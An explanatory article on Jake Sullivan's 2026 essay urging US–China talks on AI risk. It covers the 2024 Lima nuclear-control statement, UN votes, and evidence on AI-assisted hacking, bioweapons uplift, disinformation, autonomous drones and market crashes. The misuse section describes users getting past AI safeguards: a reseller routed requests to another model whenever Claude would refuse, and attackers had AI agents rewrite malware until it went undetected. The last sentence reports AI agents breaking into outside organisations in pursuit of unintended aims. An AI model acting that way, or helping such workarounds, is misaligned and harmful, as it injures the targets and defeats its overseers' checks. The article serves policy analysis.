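# Jake Sullivan's 2026 essay calling for US–China talks on AI risk

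## What does Sullivan's essay argue?

"China and America Must Get Serious About AI Risk" is an opinion essay by Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser under President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025. Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world, distributed the essay, and newspapers and institutes in several countries published it around the start of 2026. Sullivan wants the US and Chinese governments to hold regular, high-level talks about the dangers of artificial intelligence while they continue to compete for the lead.

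Sullivan calls the two countries "AI superpowers" because, in his view, no other state matches them in advanced AI. The competition centres on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies have a narrow lead, which Sullivan put at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Both governments also use export controls, or limits on selling goods or technology abroad. Washington restricts exports of the advanced chips needed to train and run large models, while Beijing restricts exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and other manufacturers depend on.

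### Sullivan's record on China and AI

Sullivan trained as a lawyer and rose through the Obama administration. The Belfer Center's official biography, *Jake Sullivan*, lists his posts as deputy chief of staff to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, head of policy planning at the State Department and national security adviser to then Vice President Biden. He also took part in the secret 2013 talks with Iran that led to an interim nuclear agreement, which gave him some experience of arms control before AI became a diplomatic subject. On 1 April 2025 he became Harvard Kennedy School's first Kissinger Professor of the Practice of Statecraft and World Order, and he teaches a course there on geopolitics in the age of AI.

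On China, Sullivan is better known for restricting technology sales than for seeking talks. In a March 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he described the policy he called "small yard, high fence". The yard is a short list of technologies with serious national security uses, and the fence is a strict ban on selling them to China. Everything else, including many ordinary chips for gaming and electronics, stays on sale. The first Trump administration had already moved to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Sullivan's team extended the idea to the chips themselves. They reasoned that computing power decides who leads in AI, so the United States should stay several chip generations ahead. In the same interview, Sullivan said President Trump's later decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China made no sense to him.

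Critics of these controls tend to name Sullivan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, for example, counts him among the American policymakers who took up the idea of "choke point" technologies and used it against China. Sullivan responds that Beijing complains about the controls because they work.

Alongside the controls, Sullivan ran a private channel to Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, and he regards the combination as the main achievement of his China policy. He calls it managed competition, which means competing hard with a rival while agreeing on limits and channels that lower the risk of disaster. He told The Wire China that the task was to "manage the competition so that it doesn't veer into conflict" and to keep some room for cooperation. His 2026 essay applies the same doctrine to AI.

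His worry about AI itself also predates the essay. Two days before he left office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI could spread extremely lethal weapons, destroy jobs and unleash "an avalanche of misinformation" if America failed to handle it well. His remedy then was mostly domestic, and the government would have to work with the AI companies to protect America's early lead and shape the global rules. The essay a year later still aims to keep that lead but centres on diplomacy with Beijing.

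This history affects the essay's credibility. American hawks cannot easily dismiss Sullivan as soft on China, but Chinese officials have an obvious reason to suspect his call for joint risk reduction, since he helped cut off their country's supply of chips. Sullivan is also judging his own work when he offers the diplomacy of 2024 as proof that talks can work.

### When the essay appeared

The essay's exact date of first publication is uncertain. The Indian newspaper Mint printed it on 1 January 2026. Asialink, a centre at the University of Melbourne, posted it on 11 January as *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), with the copyright line "Project Syndicate, 2025". The German outlet Table.Media published it on 13 January as *AI risks* (Sullivan, 2026). Sullivan refers to the rare-earth controls that China issued "this autumn", so he must have written the essay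 in late 2025. Most likely, he finished it in the last weeks of that year, Project Syndicate released it just before the new year, and most outlets ran it in January.

The wording differs a little between printings, but the argument is the same. In the Asialink version, Sullivan says that "with the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Arab News printed "in this situation" in place of "with the Chinese government", which removes the criticism of Beijing. Asialink also has the heading "Managed competition" halfway down. Arab News ran the same paragraphs without it, so an editor may well have added it. Sullivan uses the phrase in interviews, but not in the body of the essay.

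### The argument, step by step

The essay runs to about a thousand words and moves quickly. Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. **The two rivals have already managed an AI risk together.** In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a few months after officials from both countries met in Geneva to discuss AI risks. Sullivan admits that the agreement looks trivially easy. He values it because it was hard to get anyway, and because the two sides got it in the middle of a fierce technological contest.

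2. **The dangers are real and growing.** Terrorists and other non-state groups could use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, for new biological weapons, for disinformation or for drone attacks. Armed forces that rely on AI to decide faster could stumble into a war. AI-powered trading could crash a market. Further off, Sullivan can imagine grievous harm from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims other than those its makers intended.

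3. **Competition makes diplomacy more necessary.** Sullivan does not expect the race to slow down, and he says that he worked in office to keep the United States ahead. He thinks it would be "deeply irresponsible" for both countries to race without discussing the risks. He adds, in a single sentence, that they should also discuss the good AI could do for problems such as climate change and public health.

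4. **Unofficial talks cannot replace official ones.** Diplomats call negotiations between governments Track 1. Track 2 means discussions among academics, business people, former officials and civil-society groups, who have no authority to commit a government. Sullivan wants the Track 2 meetings on AI to carry on, but sees "no substitute" for direct contact between the two governments.

5. **Arms control is a useful but imperfect model.** The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. For Sullivan this shows that superpowers can take responsibility for a dangerous technology while remaining enemies. AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that call for new methods.

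6. **So the talks must start now, however modestly.** AI moves fast and diplomacy moves slowly. The rules, inspections and export controls that contain nuclear weapons took years to design and decades to maintain. If AI needs something on that scale, Sullivan reasons, each year of delay is expensive.

Sullivan's conclusion rests mostly on his claims about precedent and danger, and he spends very little space defending either. The 2024 agreement shows that Washington and Beijing can agree on something to do with AI. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree on something that requires one of them to give up an advantage, since neither government was known to want a machine in charge of its nuclear weapons.

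Sullivan lists the dangers without probabilities, examples or any ranking, beyond a hint that misalignment lies further ahead. His list also mixes two kinds of problem. A terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen threatens both countries, so each has a selfish reason to help the other stop him. But each government builds military AI partly to use against the other, and a general who believes that faster decisions win wars will not give them up just because they also make accidents more likely. Sullivan presents both kinds as risks that the two powers must address together, and never asks whether military AI needs a different sort of bargain.

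Sullivan's most interesting claim is that rivalry strengthens the case for talking, but the essay gives almost no argument for it. He explained why at Harvard in October 2026, where he warned of a "race to the bottom" in which each country is so intent on beating the other that neither will take the steps that safety requires, as The Harvard Crimson reported. On that account, each side skimps on safety because it expects the other to do the same. Talks could help by giving each some reason to expect otherwise.

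Sullivan's account of the rivalry also leaves out the American chip controls. His only example of how sharp the rivalry has become is China's export controls on rare earths. Yet he helped design the chip controls, and he told The Wire China that his team had expected China might respond with restrictions of its own, possibly on rare earths. A reader in Beijing would notice the omission at once. It matters for the argument too, because a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether the chip controls are open to negotiation, and the essay contains no answer.

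Sullivan said more about unofficial talks in the same interview. He thinks these Track 2 talks help each side understand the other's worries, which then filter up to the governments, but are of "variable usefulness" for making progress on a particular issue. He could see technologists from both countries working out practical ways to manage risk, since so much of AI is in private hands, but any real commitment would still have to come from Trump and Xi. As of March 2026, he had consulted with some of the unofficial dialogues that cover AI risk but had not yet joined one on AI himself.

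### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Sullivan lists five differences:

- Verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised, is harder for AI, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot count algorithms or discover everything that one of them can do.
- Dual use, the property of serving both civilian and military or harmful purposes, is a worse problem for AI, because a fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, while a single AI model can both advance science and help to kill people.
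- Arms control dealt chiefly with states threatening other states, whereas AI adds threats from non-state groups and from misaligned systems.
- Private companies drive AI development, at least in the United States, and they compete with one another, so more parties need a part in the discussions.
- Nobody knows how far or how fast AI will go, with some experts expecting a "normal" technology that takes decades to spread and others expecting superintelligence within a few years.

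Sullivan treats all of this as a reason for "more innovative approaches than arms control" but does not name any, which leaves a gap in the essay. If nobody can check what an algorithm does or separate the dangerous models from the useful ones, it is unclear what worthwhile promises the two governments could make to each other. A sceptic could accept every item on the list and conclude that the talks will fail.

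Sullivan has two partial replies. One is that some of the differences may help. He says non-state threats and misalignment bring "opportunities for diplomacy" as well as difficulties. The other is that uncertainty is a reason to begin early. He says that as National Security Adviser he tried to prepare the government for every scenario, from slow adoption to a sudden leap. Starting early is sensible, because an existing channel would be useful in almost any future and talking has little downside. But this argument only supports opening a channel, and gives no assurance that the channel will produce agreements that hold.

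### What the essay leaves out

Sullivan lists dangers but does not say which of them the two governments should discuss first or which subjects they should exclude. He proposes no forum, no lead officials and no draft text to follow the 2024 statement. He never mentions Donald Trump, who was president at the time and whose administration would have to negotiate. He also does not say what result would count as success or failure.

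Some of this is due to the format. A newspaper column is a poor place for a negotiating plan, and a former official who spells out terms may make them harder for his successors to accept. Within weeks, Sullivan gave more detail in a PBS interview on 9 February, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026). He said that Trump and Xi should agree that year to put their teams to work on AI risk, as Biden and Xi had done before the Geneva meeting, and that the subject belonged near the top of the agenda at their summits. He also wanted an eventual international institution for AI safety that included companies and civil society as well as governments. He doubted that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would suit a technology with so many uses.

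Even with those additions, Sullivan had not said what the two presidents should agree to. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which followed the Trump–Xi meeting of May 2026, had a more definite starting point because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Sullivan's essay contains nothing so definite, but it does specify that the talks should be between governments, at a senior level, sustained over time and held soon. A single meeting of technical staff would not meet that description, nor would a summit communiqué with no follow-up.

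## What did Biden and Xi agree in 2024, and how was it reached?

In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed a one-sentence agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. It was their last meeting before Biden left office. Sullivan offers the agreement as proof that talks can work. The two leaders reached it through a summit in California a year earlier, a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024, and a private negotiation that Sullivan has described only in outline.

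### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would work together on AI safety and risk. Sullivan, then Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs (APNSA), recalled this agreement a year later while speaking to reporters in Lima, in a session transcribed in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The two leaders did not yet agree on the nuclear sentence at Woodside.

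That sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan's essay. The summit in Woodside, California, was almost exactly a year before the Lima meeting, so negotiations must have begun around then or earlier. American officials may well have hoped to announce the result at Woodside.

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments devoted to AI risk. Sullivan calls it an "extended session" and admits that it produced no significant results, though he says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He does not name them. Singer (2026) gives a more useful account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme AI risks in detail, while China's delegation was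 made up of foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

Little came of this because a specialist in testing AI models has no power to relax a ban on chip sales, and a diplomat can add little on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Washington was also unwilling to bargain over the chip controls. Singer says the idea of easing them in return for Chinese safety commitments came up in 2024 and failed, and he thinks the United States should reject it again.

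Singer also suggests that in 2024 only the American side took the extreme risks seriously. By May 2026, he thought this had changed. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's.

Singer is an American analyst arguing for new talks. A Chinese participant might say instead that the Americans came to discuss hypothetical disasters but refused to discuss the controls that were holding back Chinese AI at the time. Xi was still complaining about the controls in Lima six months later, and Sullivan told reporters there that he wasn't surprised.

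On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, Sullivan said the Biden administration had "inaugurated an AI risk dialogue with China". This description is generous, since his essay mentions only one session.

### The wording of the Lima statement

In Lima, a reporter told Sullivan that China had refused a month or two earlier to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. The reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed, and how. Sullivan did not dispute the premise, but said he could not speak to Chinese decision-making. When pressed in another question, he replied that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and had it now.

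It is therefore unclear why China accepted in November what it had apparently refused earlier that autumn. The setting may have mattered. In Lima, Xi listed being treated as an equal among the lessons of the past four years, and he may have preferred a statement by two presidents to a text drafted by many other governments. Timing may also have mattered, since Trump had just won the election and Xi wanted a smooth handover.

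The US and China published separate accounts of the meeting, known as readouts, and no joint text, though Sullivan's essay loosely calls the result a "joint statement". The American readout is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China published two. The main one, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped 08:28 on 17 November. The ministry published a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), at 12:04 the same day.

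| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout, 08:28 | Chinese overview, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent, with only cooperation and "AI for good for all" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Same words | Same words |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

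The nuclear phrase is identical in all three documents, and the 12:04 overview follows the American readout almost clause by clause. Two press offices working separately would not produce that match by chance, so negotiators must have settled the language beforehand and left each government to publish it in its own way. The overview also lists the AI passages among the leaders' "common understandings", which is about the most formal status a readout can give them.

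The omissions from the 08:28 readout are harder to explain. It runs to more than a thousand words, most of them on Xi's views of the relationship, so space was not the problem. It included the nuclear sentence but left out AI risk, AI safety and the military use of AI. Less than four hours later, the ministry put the full set of commitments on record. Perhaps somebody in Beijing had been reluctant, somebody in Washington noticed the omissions and telephoned, or the first readout was written in haste.

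The sentence about nuclear weapons does not mention AI. The surrounding sentences and officials' comments connect it to AI, and without them a reader could take it for a general remark about nuclear restraint. *Reading between the lines*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, linked the sentence to Russian sabre-rattling and judged it the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise mostly repeated the one from Woodside.

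Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. China had not previously said it, NPR noted in a report on WUTC (2024). For the United States, the Lima sentence restated existing policy, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public account of nuclear policy, had already promised to keep a human in the loop.

### What the promise leaves open

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects attacks and orders nuclear use. Specialists often add communications and call it NC3. In a suspected attack, satellites and radars pick up a launch, and software sorts the signals. Officers judge whether the attack is real, advisers lay out the options, the president chooses, and a communications network carries the order to the crews.

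The Lima statement covers the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could give AI most of the work leading up to that decision without breaking the agreement. A leader who receives a false warning from an AI system, and has minutes to act on it, can then make a catastrophic decision while remaining in full formal control.

The promise could have been broader. France and the United Kingdom, quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), say their long-standing policy is to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers early warning and advice to commanders, and "executing" covers what happens after the order. The American promise of 2022 was about as broad. Biden therefore accepted narrower wording from Xi than his own government already applied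 to itself, possibly because China would agree to nothing broader.

Even within its narrow scope, the sentence is vague. In *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani ask how governments should define human control, what qualifies as oversight, and how anyone can be held to account in such a secretive field. The Lima texts do not address these questions. They also provide for no inspections or exchange of data, and set no date for another meeting. If one side broke the promise, the other would probably find out only through its own intelligence, if at all.

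The 2024 agreement covers conventional weapons only in its line about prudence and responsibility, which rules out nothing. The subject was still unresolved at the UN in November 2026, when Russia was holding up talks on weapons that choose their own targets, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The talks ended with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. That same month, the United States and China reached a separate understanding on military AI.

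Sullivan told reporters in Lima that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He classed the new sentence instead as nuclear risk reduction, the range of practices that help countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation, and said he was not predicting further steps.

### Did Russia object, and did China take a risk?

Sullivan gives two reasons why the sentence was hard to get. He says the Chinese are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. He also says Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral deal would "open daylight" between Moscow and Beijing. His essay cites no meeting or vote for the claim about Russia, but it can be partly checked against later UN votes.

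In October 2025 Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The draft is the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, demanding human control and oversight over entire command systems and urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. The demand is not legally binding. On the same day the Assembly voted on two broader resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on autonomous weapons. The results below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), except for China's abstention on the nuclear resolution, which RSIS reports.

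| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |

Russia did oppose this kind of language in 2025, a year after Lima, which makes Sullivan's account of its earlier behaviour plausible but doesn't prove it. However, the United States voted the same way as Russia on all three texts, and Britain and France also opposed the nuclear one. The 2025 record alone would not suggest that Russia was a special obstacle.

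Russia's stated reason, according to RSIS, was that the General Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Biden and Xi were doing that in Lima, so by that reasoning Russia had little ground for complaint, although its private reaction may have been different.

The rest of the Lima meeting suggests that the agreement posed little risk to China's relations with Russia. Biden pressed Xi over Chinese support for Russia's defence industry and over North Korean troops in Russia, and the Chinese ministry's readout defended China's position on Ukraine as fair, so Russian officials could not have thought that China was changing sides. By the end of 2025, China was evidently willing to differ from Russia on military AI, since it did not side with Russia in any of three votes held in one morning. Those votes do not settle how Russia saw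 the agreement in 2024, because an abstention in New York is a smaller gesture than a deal with the American president.

Sullivan's point about Chinese scepticism looks stronger than his point about Russia because it fits China's refusal in Seoul and the delegation Beijing sent to Geneva.

### What the nuclear powers objected to

The United States voted against General Assembly resolution 80/23, even though the text takes note of the American and Chinese affirmation of 16 November 2024 and urges other countries to make similar declarations. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

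According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France said they could not support a resolution that ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for disarmament, such as checking that states have given up their weapons.

So these governments were apparently willing to promise that a human will make the final decision, but not to accept a demand that also covered the surrounding systems, where they see uses for AI. The narrow scope of the Lima sentence now looks more deliberate, because it leaves out roughly the areas where both sides have military interests.

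The American vote on military AI in general is worse news for Sullivan's proposal. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden. In 2025, under Trump, it voted no, and its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes arms control. The vote did not cancel the Lima statement, but it showed how quickly a new administration could reverse its predecessor's position on a closely related subject.

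The UN process continued regardless. The general resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first UN gathering on the subject. Resolution 80/23 also put nuclear command systems on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting an initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction, according to Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported that in early December the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over those weapons, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend.

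### Was the statement cheap?

Sullivan's own remarks support most of the sceptical case against the agreement. He told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, so neither country had to give anything up to keep the promise. The promise was also fragile, because Sullivan had no assurance that Trump would carry it out. When asked if he had any, he said "No, obviously not".

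Sullivan replies that the sentence mattered mainly because it showed that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on something in this area. He saw a danger that they might be unable to agree on anything. "You need to start somewhere," he said in Lima. Within about a year, most of the General Assembly had voted for a text that presented the principle as an example to other states. RSIS argues that the nuclear powers would have had little reason to vote against resolution 80/23 if non-binding language were worthless. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, is less enthusiastic and treats the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit.

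Both sides of this argument are partly right, because the promise was easy to keep but evidently hard to obtain, given that it took more than a year. Sullivan presents that difficulty as a sign of how much the two governments achieved, but it could equally count against his argument. If it takes more than a year to agree on a sentence that no reasonable person opposes, a limit on something that either military wants could take far longer, and AI will keep advancing in the meantime.

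Biden and Xi told their officials to work on AI risk, the officials negotiated in private, and a year later the presidents endorsed identical words on a nuclear question that China had not addressed before. The Lima agreement does support the smaller claim that this method can work, at least when neither side has to give up much.

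## How real are the dangers of misuse, market failure and loss of control?

By December 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about the dangers on Sullivan's list, and it supported some of his warnings much better than others. Much of it came from the companies that build the models, especially Anthropic, and was limited to what they looked for and chose to publish.

### Cyberattacks

In a serious break-in to a computer network, the attackers map the network, find a weak point, get in, move from machine to machine and work out which data are worth stealing. Each step used to need skilled people, so a group's size limited how many targets it could attack at once. An AI agent, meaning a model that runs commands and uses software tools by itself, can do much of this work on many targets in parallel, while a person picks the victims and reviews the results.

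In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack in which AI did most of the work, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The company suspected a state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says every class of attacker the company investigated had since adopted the same method.

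In one case, hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic links them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments have tied to Russian intelligence. Defenders usually identify and block such spies' malicious software, which forces the spies to spend time building something new. This group had AI agents check whether security products had detected its software and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

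Criminals got similar help. Anthropic banned users it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of these users broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The thief then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

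AI-assisted hacking is therefore well established, but Sullivan went further and warned of terrorists and other non-state groups paralysing critical infrastructure. Anthropic's cases are mostly espionage, theft and extortion. In the case closest to an infrastructure attack, extortionists who targeted an energy company said they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes, though they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Spies want quiet access and criminals want payment, so neither gains much from a blackout. A terrorist group might, but Anthropic's summary of the users it caught does not mention terrorists.

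It is also hard to tell how much difference AI made. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases and judged for itself how much its models had helped. Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, were used in none of the misuse apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, so the record mostly covers what people did with weaker models. The safeguards on the strongest models may work, or attackers may not have caught up yet.

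Officials outside the industry are also worried. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the financial system for the G20 group of large economies. In August 2026 he wrote to G20 finance ministers that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", and he singled out cybersecurity, according to *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026). His two-page letter warned of the risks but did not measure them. Still, his argument is close to Sullivan's, and he has no stake in defending American policy on China.

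### Biological weapons

An AI model could help someone make a biological weapon by explaining published science, planning experiments and working out why an experiment failed, but it cannot do the physical laboratory work. That work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain through repetition, and for years nobody had tested on any scale whether a chatbot could make up for the lack of it.

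*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of the question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants received safety and AI training, but no other teaching and no written procedures. Together, their tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

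Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished. The AI group did better at growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

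The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group thought less of their assistants at the end than near the beginning. Even so, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Only nine participants finished in total, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on the main measure. Its results do make a very large effect unlikely for novices working alone with models of that date. A group with some training and more than eight weeks might do better with the same tools.

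Computer-based tests gave more worrying results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of hard biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without it. The headline figure of a 4.16-fold improvement appears to be an odds ratio, as accuracy rose a little more than threefold. There was no such gain on a test of long written answers about virology. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that models improve people's knowledge much more than their practical ability, at least among beginners.

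The models have also improved since mid-2025. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 fell well short of giving sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research. By September 2026 the company could no longer say this about its current models, and it had launched Claude Fable 5 with tighter limits on biology questions. Anthropic describes this as caution because the evidence is uncertain. Its concern is also about skilled users, whereas Hong and colleagues studied beginners, so the two findings do not contradict each other. No comparable laboratory trial has tested the 2026 models or studied trained biologists.

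Anthropic also described five cases of troubling biological research on its own platform, which it believes is the first such disclosure by a private company. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-backed programmes, who had got around its restrictions on access from certain countries. Anthropic does not claim they meant harm and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. In one case, its filters blocked a request for help with a funding application to study how a mosquito-borne virus could become more dangerous. The work was to take place at a military research institute. The request would normally have come through a reseller's platform, whose operators set it up to send such requests to a competitor's model whenever Claude was likely to refuse.

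That workaround helps Sullivan's case, because strict safeguards at one company achieve little if a user can take the same question to another. But he wrote about terrorists with novel pathogens, and there is still no public example of this involving AI. The cases Anthropic found involved laboratories with government support, which an agreement about terrorists would not affect.

### Disinformation and attack drones

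Generative models can produce convincing text and voices at little cost in almost any language, so one operator can run many fake personas. The clearest measure of scale comes from a dating-app fraud. According to Anthropic, a studio in China used more than 4,700 AI personas to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. A political operator could use the same method. Anthropic also caught a user in Iran cloning the voices of three Iranian writers for propaganda. But message counts measure only the operator's effort. None of these cases shows that AI propaganda changed many minds, let alone that it could "destabilise governments and societies", as Sullivan put it.

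Drones fit his worry about non-state groups better. AI can steer a drone towards its target by camera, and can in principle choose the target as well. From May 2026 a small team in Russia, apparently freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the swarm to pick out targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. A separate cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired one rocket and within hours asked Claude why the flight had failed.

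Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group fielded a working weapon. It banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. Small teams are clearly trying to build such weapons. AI can do the work of the software engineers they lack, but they still need motors, explosives and somewhere to test.

### A market crash

Sullivan's warning about markets is the most conditional item on his list. He says AI-powered trading "could cause a market crash in the absence of adequate firewalling". The mechanism behind such a crash is older than modern AI. If many traders follow similar rules, the same piece of news makes them all sell together. The falling price then triggers other traders' rules for selling in a decline. Firms that normally stand ready to buy withdraw because of the turmoil. With few buyers left, each new sale lowers the price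 more than it would on an ordinary day.

Something like this happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index of American shares was down about 9% on the day, but it recovered much of the loss within minutes. The two US market regulators traced the fall to a large fund selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the market. The fund had set a simple program to sell at a pace tied to the volume of trading, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

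No program in that story was intelligent, and each did roughly what its owner had asked. The damage came from how they interacted. A five-second pause was enough to break the loop, which supports Sullivan's proviso about firewalls. US regulators later added automatic pauses for individual shares.

AI could make the problem worse if it makes traders more alike. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that this could happen because traders might rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that AI agents could move customers' deposits out of a troubled bank faster than the bank could react, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The FSB had raised a similar concern about herd-like behaviour a year earlier, according to Sharecafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks*.

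The Bank of England has been the most persistent in warning about AI agents in financial markets. In June 2026 its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading agents could amplify market swings if they react in unison, and that they may need new regulation (Constantin 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that agents might also collude, which they could do without instruction if they learn that competing less is more profitable (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month the full committee warned about agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

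These officials all describe what AI could do to markets. They offer a plausible mechanism and a historical case involving simpler software, but none points to a crash that modern AI has caused. Even a news summary of the FSB's 2025 warning, *Global financial watchdogs to ramp up monitoring of AI*, reported that empirical evidence was limited. It is also unclear how much AI will make traders behave alike, since firms profit by spotting what their rivals miss and so have a reason to use different models and data.

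### Misalignment

Sullivan placed grievous harm from misalignment "further ahead" than the other dangers he described. Within months after the essay appeared, AI agents had broken into several outside organisations while pursuing aims their makers had not intended.

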